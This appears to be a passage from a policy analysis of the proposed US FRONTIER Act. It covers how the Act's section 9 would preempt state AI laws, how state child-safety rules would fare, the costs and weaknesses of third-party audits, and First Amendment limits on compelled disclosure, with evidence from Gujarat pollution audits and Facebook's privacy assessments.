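The June draft of the Great American AI Act had 45 sections, on subjects as different as school lessons and labour statistics. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

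While the earlier draft was still under discussion, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Congress should displace state AI laws one issue at a time. He thought it made no political sense to override state child safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in exchange for a bill with no child safety provisions. In July 2025, the Senate had shown how unpopular broad preemption could be by voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

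Bullock's view of the two bills is some evidence that narrowing a bill helps. He judged that the June draft would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption, and a month later he praised the FRONTIER Act. But his argument is mainly about how many state laws Congress should displace, and a bill could add federal duties towards children without displacing any state law on the subject.

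Adding child protections might win votes, since the KIDS Act passed the House while the narrower FRONTIER Act has not left committee. But it would also bring the Senate's dispute over a duty of care into a bill that has so far avoided it. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating another bipartisan AI safety bill in September. An Anthropic researcher's resignation and warning about human extinction largely prompted that effort. Senators responding to that fear have little reason to reopen the dispute over children's online safety.

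### What section 9 would take from the states

In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, section 9 bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- transparency, meaning the disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them and what it finds;
- outside auditing and verification of that work;
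- incident reporting, meaning reports to a government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model.

A savings clause, which protects certain state laws from preemption, then lists what states may still do. They may:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers;
- regulate the use or deployment of AI systems, including through consumer protection and privacy law, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release";
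- protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems;
- set rules for the state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The examples in the clause on minors include sexually explicit content, content promoting self-harm, age verification and parental controls. Emotional dependence is not among them, but the list ends with "or similar matters", so a state law on dependence would probably qualify.

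Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and excludes companies that only deploy one. Fernlight rents its model, so it is outside the definition and states could regulate it much as they do now. But the definition has no minimum size. If a small company trained a biology model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the federal threshold, the rest of the act would require nothing of it, yet section 9 would stop a state from requiring it to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

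### A state law with two plans

Suppose a state passes a law modelled on Utah's HB 286 after the FRONTIER Act takes effect. Northgate must publish a public safety plan and a child protection plan, hire an auditor to check both, and report incidents involving public safety or child protection.

| Part of the state law | Does it fall within the three subjects? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Yes, transparency | Displaced |
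| Audit of the public safety plan | Yes, auditing | Displaced |
| Reports of stolen weights or loss of control | Yes, incident reporting | Displaced |
| Child protection plan | No | Survives |
| Audit of the child protection plan | No | Survives |
| Reports of harm to a child | Probably, as safety incidents | Survives under the clause on minors |

The child protection plan falls outside the transparency and auditing subjects, which cover only catastrophic risks. Even if a court disagreed, the clause on minors would protect the plan. California's SB 1119, with its child safety audits for companion chatbots, should be safe for the same reasons.

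Only the second defence is available for reports of harm to a child. Section 9 mentions catastrophic harm in parts of its definition of incident reporting, but it also covers "safety or security incidents" in general, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a chatbot encouraged self-harm despite its safeguards, that would count. If the state required reports about users of every age, Northgate might have to report a seventeen-year-old's suicide attempt but not a nineteen-year-old's.

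ARI may have had gaps like this in mind when it warned that drafting problems could extend the bill's preemption to laws that protect patients and consumers. Congress could fix this gap by limiting the first part of the incident definition to catastrophic harm, as the bill already does in the second part.

How a state drafts its law would matter too. In a law like HB 286, a judge could strike the public safety plan and leave a working law to protect children. With a combined plan like the one in Illinois's SB 3261, a judge would have to cut individual clauses and then decide whether the rest still made sense.

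### Publishing child-safety tests before a release

Suppose the state also requires Northgate to publish the results of its child-safety tests before it releases a new model. Northgate's lawyers would point out that the savings clause on use and deployment does not protect laws that impose duties over a model's evaluation or release. The publication requirement looks very much like such a duty.

That argument has two weaknesses. The restriction appears only in the clause on use and deployment, and the clause on minors has no similar restriction. More importantly, a savings clause does not displace any state law. A law that fails to qualify for one is preempted only if it falls within the three subjects. The transparency subject covers test results "with respect to catastrophic risks", and a test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal fourteen-year-old does not concern those risks, so the state's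 duty should survive.

Northgate could still argue that the clause on minors doesn't cover a duty to test before release, because the clause protects laws about harms "arising from the use of AI systems" and the duty concerns development. The state could answer that the tests exist to predict what will happen when children use the product. Northgate could also argue that, if the clause had no limits, a state could regulate all AI training by calling it child protection.

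Courts do look past such labels. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. If a state demanded the results of every safety test "for the protection of minors", including the pathogen tests, a court would probably look past the stated purpose. A state could protect itself by naming the harms to children that the tests must cover.

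Another weakness is that the savings clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies to section 9 but not the rest of the act. Federal law can also displace state law by implication, for example when a state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Northgate might argue that a state's tests interfered with the federal system of assessments. That argument would probably fail, given how clearly section 9 leaves the protection of children to the states, but replacing "section" with "Act" would weaken it further.

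The same duty would have been at far greater risk under the June draft. For three years, the Great American AI Act would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development to include evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it met safety thresholds. It exempted laws on post-deployment activities, but Bullock expected courts to look at a state law's practical effect rather than its stated subject. He thought even chatbot laws that apply to operators, such as Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, might be displaced if companies could comply only by changing how they trained a model.

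### What "new" might mean

The bill does not say what makes an obligation "new", and at least three readings are possible.

"New" might mean enacted after the president signs the FRONTIER Act. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would then stay in force, and only later laws would be preempted. Massachusetts's evaluation rules would survive if the state enacted them a week before the signing, but not a week after. A court would also have to decide whether an amendment to an old law counts as new.

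"New" might instead mean different from what the federal act requires. Illinois could then keep enforcing its annual compliance audit, which closely resembles the federal one. Massachusetts could not require outside evaluations every 120 days, no matter when it passed such a law, because the federal act contains no such duty.

On the broadest reading, any duty owed to a state is new because it adds to the federal one, so all three existing laws would lose their main provisions. This would best serve the sponsors' purpose. According to Ripon Advance, their summary promises uniform national standards that avoid a patchwork of state rules, and a patchwork would remain if all the existing laws survived. But this reading makes the word "new" meaningless, and courts try to avoid interpreting a statute that way.

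States could not count on a court to resolve the doubt in their favour. The Supreme Court used to presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law unless it had made that purpose clear, but in 2016 it held that the presumption no longer applies when a statute has an express preemption clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019). Congress could remove the doubt with a date, or with a phrase such as "different from or in addition to the requirements of this Act".

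The ambiguity hardly affects laws for children, because the clause on minors protects them whether they are old or new.

### Who wants preemption, and how much

Obernolte and Trahan want a national standard for frontier AI. In a joint op-ed for the June draft, they pointed out that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes them as writing, "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." Their argument applies at least as strongly to children, since a teenager in a state with no chatbot law can download the same app as a teenager in California, yet their bill would still let children's protection depend on where they live.

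A document from Trahan's office said the June draft would have "federalized" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the national standards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The same document listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace.

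Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the draft turned the floor under state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that states had already done far more than the draft on child safety. Bullock said child safety advocates also opposed the draft. The FRONTIER Act's exception for minors addresses much of this criticism about children, but not Carson's later complaint that the bill would permanently restrict what states can do about catastrophic risk.

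Even the White House, which has pressed hardest for preemption, would leave child safety to the states. Its legislative framework makes exceptions for child safety and state procurement, according to Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*. Section 9 also makes exceptions for both.

In June, Anthropic opposed preemption unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Even then, it said, preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to act on child safety and consumer protection. The Advanced AI Framework specifies that Congress should displace state law only for the particular functions it takes over, such as licensing evaluators, and that courts should resolve doubts in favour of the states. Under the framework, a company that complied with the federal rules would get no immunity under state law. If section 9 also required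 courts to resolve doubts in favour of the states, the dispute over "new" would matter much less.

Anthropic's October draft bill was harder to reconcile with this. It would have overridden some state AI laws, and a spokesperson said that it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). After safety advocates protested, Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

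Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was also much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If so, Anthropic was offering preemption in return for less than it had demanded in June. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objected that a company shows what it would accept when it circulates a bill.

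*Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December that he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its task. The June framework is therefore a better guide than the draft to what the company says it wants, though the draft may better indicate what it would accept.

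OpenAI has sought uniform rules by encouraging states to pass matching bills, an approach its lobbyist Chris Lehane promotes as "reverse federalism", according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic pushes states to compete on ever-tougher AI safety rules* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Anthropic wanted each new state law to be stricter than the last. The three existing state laws already share most of their definitions, so part of what OpenAI wants has already happened. But matching bills would do little for children if every state copied Illinois's SB 315, which has no child protection plan.

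### What children could gain and lose

In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported negotiations in Congress over a deal that would preempt state AI laws in return for children's online safety legislation. A broader FRONTIER Act could make a similar trade in a single bill.

A federal child protection plan would apply in every state, so children would gain most in states that have done nothing. The Under Secretary could also set minimum requirements that no state agency has the staff to write. A federal office might notice patterns that states would miss. Suppose sixty teenagers in thirty states injure themselves after conversations with the same chatbot. Each state might receive two reports and give them little attention, whereas a federal office would receive all sixty.

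The danger is that companies might ask Congress to preempt state laws in return. Bullock called "one-to-one" preemption, in which Congress would displace state transparency, auditing and reporting laws only where it supplied its own, a reasonable compromise for catastrophic risk. If Congress added children to the federal framework on the same terms, it could displace California's audits of companion chatbots and its yearly reports on crisis referrals. State bans on conduct, such as sexual role-play with minors, would be less likely to be displaced because they require no plan, audit or report.

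The federal replacement might also be weaker or arrive late. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that described its practices in general terms. If a federal law accepted a child protection plan like that, no state could require a better one. ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws immediately, without waiting for its private assessors to start work. If Congress treated child safety audits the same way, California could lose its audits long before federal audits began.

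The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act shows that Congress can regulate a subject without displacing all state law on it. The Act forbids states to impose liability "inconsistent" with its own rules. In *Cara Jones v. Google LLC*, a federal appeals court held that families could still bring state-law claims consistent with the federal requirements. That wording would let parents sue under state law over conduct that Congress had also forbidden. It might not protect stricter state rules, since a company could argue that they were inconsistent with the federal ones.

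Congress could avoid the problem by adding a child protection plan to the FRONTIER Act and leaving the clause on minors as it is. Every child would then have the federal minimum, and California could keep its audits. Companies would have less reason to support the bill, because they would gain federal duties towards children without losing any state ones. If they would accept the plan only if Congress gave up the clause, children in the states with the strongest laws would probably be better off with the narrow bill, at least until federal assessors had shown they could do the work.

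## The case against mandatory disclosure and audits

When Illinois legislators considered SB 315 in May 2026, several technology trade groups told them that competent auditors did not exist. Any plan to extend audits to cover harm to children would need such auditors. The groups also objected to the cost and to the risk that outsiders would leak secrets. A separate First Amendment objection is more serious for requirements that address harm to children than for those that address catastrophic risk.

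### Auditing without agreed standards

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The trade association NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no such standards existed for the safety of frontier models and that nobody certified auditors to apply them. In its view, a developer would have to hire an unqualified auditor to apply undefined criteria, or risk a penalty of up to $3 million. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) also thought there were too few qualified auditors. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. One legislator had complained that the bill would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor, but amendments then set out who could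 do the work.

A mandate that comes too early could also make weak standards permanent. Suppose the first auditors of Northgate, the hypothetical large developer, accept a signed memo as proof that the company ran its pathogen test. By the third year, every developer keeps such memos, and an auditor who asks for the raw test logs seems unreasonable and loses clients. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), a letter to Governor Pritzker, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked that Illinois first find out whether credible auditors exist and what standards they would apply, as Virginia has decided to do.

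*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which supports audits, acknowledges that there are no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that Illinois requires only a compliance audit, and not until 2028. An auditor can check whether Northgate ran a test before a launch without any advanced science, as long as Northgate promised something definite. The center gives "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of a promise that nobody can audit.

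The objection is much stronger against adequacy assessments. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be "unreasonable", and an IVO weighing benefits against risks under the FRONTIER Act would face the same difficulty. NetChoice also attacked a definition of child safety risk based on "severe emotional distress", because what distresses one child may not distress another. Utah's HB 286 and Illinois's SB 3261 both used that phrase, though Illinois enacted SB 315 without a child protection plan.

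Waiting might not produce better standards. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post, argues that regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power set standards before the safety science was mature, and that the pressure to meet those standards produced the science. RAND reviewed compliance regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that oversight bodies created them in the belief that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. These precedents are a good argument against waiting indefinitely, since few people will train as AI auditors if nobody has to hire them, but a weaker argument for letting untested assessors judge adequacy now. A legislature could require compliance audits now and add adequacy assessments once there are assessors fit to license.

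### What a clean report would mean

NetChoice called the audit requirement "theater" because it would look like accountability without letting anyone assess compliance. Even a competent audit could mislead the public, since most readers will not know how closely the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the depth of an audit clear.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
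|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Mostly the company's own statements, usually over a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Mostly direct evidence, gathered over months | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full information about all company activities, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
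| AAL-4, very high | Checks on hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A mother who read that Northgate had passed its audit would probably not guess that at AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust.

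A clean report can also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level and expire when its assumptions no longer hold. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for Northgate, whose IVO must correct an outdated finding within seven days, but not for the annual compliance audit. These changes would make a report harder to misread, but they would not help if the auditor missed the fault, as auditors in other industries sometimes have.

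### Cost and the advantage of large companies

NetChoice argued that SB 315 would hurt start-ups most, because large companies can more easily absorb the cost of compliance. Homewood, Williams and colleagues support outside reviews in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), but they agree that some costs stay the same however small the review. Staff have to sit for interviews, managers have to negotiate terms, and lawyers have to check which documents the reviewer may see.

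No sound estimate of these costs exists, because nobody has yet carried out an audit under one of these laws. Brundage and colleagues say their own estimates carry "very high uncertainty". Their figures vary with the length of the audit and the access it needs, and seem to exclude the developer's own staff time. Several of these researchers work at the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits of this kind.

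Even so, the figures are small beside the spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act. A company enters the middle tier when it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. A $600,000 audit would cost 0.18% of that, a $1 million audit 0.3%, and even a $10 million audit only 3%. Northgate's tier starts at about $3.3 billion a year, so a $5 million assessment would cost about 0.15%. Audits can take a larger share of revenue. A company can enter the middle tier with revenue just above $50 million in three years, or about $17 million a year, and a $1 million audit would cost 6% of that.

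Estimates for other AI rules are not much more reliable. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of a strict version of the EU's duties at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department estimated that quarterly reporting by developers of advanced models would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* calculates that this would be about 333 hours per company if there were 15, and notes that three trade groups, including CCIA and TechNet, thought the total was far too low.

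The cost objection is therefore weak against audits of frontier developers, but much stronger against extending those audits to every company whose chatbot might harm a child. Illinois's SB 3261 would have required child safety plans from chatbot providers with revenue of $25 million. If it had also required AAL-1 audits, a provider of that size would have paid 1.2% to 2.4% of its revenue for them. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that AI systems could run evaluations and compile the reports, which might eventually make audits affordable for smaller firms.

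Large companies could also gain an advantage by shaping the rules. Anthropic recommended some of the amendments to Illinois's SB 315, according to CNHI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. New competitors would then have to follow rules that suit their rivals' existing methods. This is a fair concern, but large companies were on both sides. Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple and Amazon as partners, opposed the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

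The trade groups that oppose audits may also oppose narrow rules. CCIA, for example, opposed Illinois's bill on AI companions unless legislators amended it (*SB 316*, 2026).

### Outsiders with access to secrets

Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, told WIRED that SB 315 would force companies to "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". NetChoice welcomed the national standard in the June draft of the Great American AI Act but raised a similar concern about trade secrets. The danger is greater for frontier AI than for most industries because a thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a hostile government might pay well for notes on how a company trained it.

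Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. The study counted third parties of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how often auditors cause leaks, but the Capital One case shows that reviewers can misuse what they learn.

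Companies can reduce the risk by making auditors read documents in a guarded room, logging every file they open and dividing the work so that nobody sees everything. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer bar compliance auditors from copying material or even taking notes. Compliance auditors also rarely need the model weights, because they work mainly from records. But tighter security can make an audit worse. For example, an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a March test log with a June one.

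Adequacy assessments may require access to the model itself. Engineers are developing secure computing environments in which an assessor could run tests without seeing the developer's secrets or revealing the test questions to the developer. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

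### The voluntary alternative

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and directs agencies to work out a voluntary framework with developers. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a similar order because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

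The best argument for this approach is that officials can quickly replace the classified tests if a new model makes them too easy, without asking Congress to amend a law or waiting for public comments on a regulation. Companies may also share more with officials who cannot fine them for what they find. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then put into law.

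Trahan replied that her bill would place responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security apparatus. A company can also leave a voluntary arrangement when testing becomes inconvenient, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) suggests that the order might have mandatory implications in practice. The White House does not oppose audits as such, since the accord that six companies signed with Trump in September includes a commitment to external auditors.

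The order offers children almost no protection. Its tests measure hacking ability, so they would not detect a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Opponents of child safety mandates rely more on market pressure. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told Deseret News (2026) that AI companies had already responded quickly to market forces, and that legislators should not write rules around "a handful of unrepresentative users". Companies lose customers over faults that those customers notice and dislike, but a lonely fourteen-year-old may enjoy the conversations that make him dependent, and his parents may never see them.

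### When the state may make a company speak

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak. When a company challenges a disclosure law, the court decides what kind of speech the law requires and then applies one of three tests, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in its analysis of the KIDS Act:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test when the required speech is not commercial. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve it, and few laws pass.
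- Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must advance an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.
- A more lenient test applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's own goods or services. The law must be reasonably related to a sufficient government interest, and it must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

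The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised "no fee if you lose" terms to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. A business has little legitimate interest in hiding such a fact, and customers can decide what it means. Requiring a company to state an opinion is more intrusive, because the company may have to argue for a view it rejects. Northgate would have little reason to object to publishing how many minors mentioned suicide to its chatbot, but explaining how much the chatbot harms children would require it to take a side in a dispute among psychologists.

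California lost two cases because of this difference. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to report whether services children were likely to use could expose them to harmful or potentially harmful content, and to plan how to reduce that risk. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the requirement. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions on what might harm children and in effect made them act as censors. It contrasted these reports with a California privacy rule that only requires companies to disclose how many privacy requests they receive.

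The following month, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court ruled against parts of a California law on social media. The law required large platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. California defended the law as a transparency measure. The court held that strict scrutiny still applied, because the reports would reveal a company's opinions on controversial subjects.

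xAI had less success against a law that mainly requires facts. California makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of the data they used for training. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled it to speak and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal trial judge declined to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That is not a final judgment, and it does not bind other courts.

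A safety framework for catastrophic risk contains opinions too, but much of it describes the company's own tests and procedures. A child protection plan like the one in Utah's HB 286 is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because the company has to assess whether its chatbot's words could cause a child severe emotional distress. That assessment closely resembles the reports at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. A state could answer that California's reports covered other people's speech, whereas Northgate would be assessing its own product. It could also argue that a chatbot's replies are not protected speech at all. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to side with a chatbot company on that question at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in Illinois or New York, though judges there may find them persuasive.

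The FRONTIER Act raises a similar problem because it would make Northgate post on its own website an outsider's opinion on whether its safeguards are adequate. The Massachusetts bill would have the evaluator publish the findings instead, which should be easier to defend.

### The legal risk of narrow rules

A rule aimed at a specific harm can avoid forcing a developer to express an opinion, but it may restrict what a chatbot can say or who can use it. The Congressional Research Service notes that rules against particular content can trigger strict scrutiny, while courts have found that some limits on a platform's design do not restrict speech.

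Age checks have had clearer support since *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires a website to verify users' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because states may keep such material from children and the law burdened adults' access only incidentally. The table shows how these rulings might apply to chatbots.

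| Duty on the company | Closest ruling or test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report how often minors mention suicide and how often the hotline number appears | Lenient test for facts | Low |
| Assess whether the chatbot could cause severe emotional distress | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | High |
| Verify age before offering sexual content | *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* | Low |
| Verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions | Rulings against limits on minors' access to online platforms | High |
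| Switch off a design feature for minors | Rulings on design limits | Low or moderate |

The GUARD Act is in the fourth row because its age checks and its ban would reach far beyond sexual content. A ban on sexual role-play with minors would be much easier to defend. A ban on encouraging a child's suicide also targets particular content, but the state's interest in it is extremely strong. That ban would need to allow conversations about suicide that help a child.

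### Reports that only a regulator reads

A state could also ask for confidential reports. The company would not have to address the public, and because the state would keep the reports secret, the company would struggle to argue that its trade secrets had been destroyed. Businesses routinely file tax returns and accident reports with government agencies, and these filings rarely raise a serious free speech question. The FRONTIER Act would use confidential channels for incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

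Courts can still block a reporting requirement when the reports are confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, companies had to give their assessments of harm only to the state, on request, but the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement anyway. A requirement to report facts privately is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that asks for opinions about harm.

The law on harm to children most likely to survive a court challenge would combine narrow rules on sexual content and product features with required reports of specific facts, such as how often a chatbot continued a conversation about self-harm after showing a hotline number. An auditor could check those figures without making the company declare its product harmful. A requirement to write a broad child protection plan is more likely to be struck down, even if only a regulator reads the plan. Keeping the factual reports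 confidential would add some legal protection, but it would prevent parents and journalists from comparing companies' figures.

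## Whether auditors paid by the audited firm find its faults

An auditor could count how often Northgate's chatbot carried on a conversation about self-harm, but a high count would embarrass the company. Under both Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act, Northgate chooses its compliance auditor, pays the fee and decides each year whether to hire the same firm again, so an auditor who reports every fault may lose the client. Overlooking faults also saves the auditor money, because looking for them is the expensive part of the job.

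Professional pride or fear of losing a licence might outweigh these incentives. The best evidence on this comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in their water and smoke, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

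The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose 233 plants at random for a new kind of audit and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new audits differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
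- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the plants under the old rules to find out how often ordinary auditors misreported. The engineers measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, who did not know that anyone would check.

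Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. If plants had been controlling their pollution just well enough to comply, the engineers would have found the same cluster. The auditors had evidently made up many of their figures.

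The pattern was the same for other pollutants. Under the old rules, the engineers found about 44 of every 100 readings above the legal limit, while the auditors reported only about 15, so the auditors hid roughly 29 violations per 100 readings. Under the new rules, they hid about 5, around 80% fewer.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new audits, so better auditors did not cause the change. Evidently, a firm that lied for a client who paid it could report truthfully when someone else paid and might check its work.

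Pollution also fell at the plants with the new audits. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, so honest audits evidently did not make most offenders comply.

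The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy may have had its own effect, because reported pollution jumped when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant could bribe even an assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor paid too little could not afford to take them.

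Two conditions in Gujarat may not hold for AI. An engineer can measure the same pollutant at a chimney again, which is much easier than repeating a judgment about whether a safeguard is adequate. The regulator also punished violations often. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so they had good reason to fear an honest report.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

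A technology company's audits can fail even when a federal agency has ordered them. In 2011, Facebook agreed to settle FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for twenty years. Facebook selected the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for the work.

A researcher's personality quiz on Facebook collected data on the people who took it and their friends, up to 87 million people. The researcher passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew of the transfer by December 2015. In its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, and it did not flag the transfer. The public learned the scale of the transfer from journalists and a whistleblower in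 2018.

PwC may have failed without going easy on its client. Its assessment relied heavily on controls that Facebook's own managers had described, and an assessor can confirm that such controls exist without learning what outside developers do with the data. An auditor checking compliance with Northgate's framework could similarly miss a danger that the framework doesn't cover.

In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and issued a new order that required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves and not to rely primarily on what managers told them. The order did less to change the assessors' incentives, because Facebook still pays for the assessments.

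### Checking the accountants

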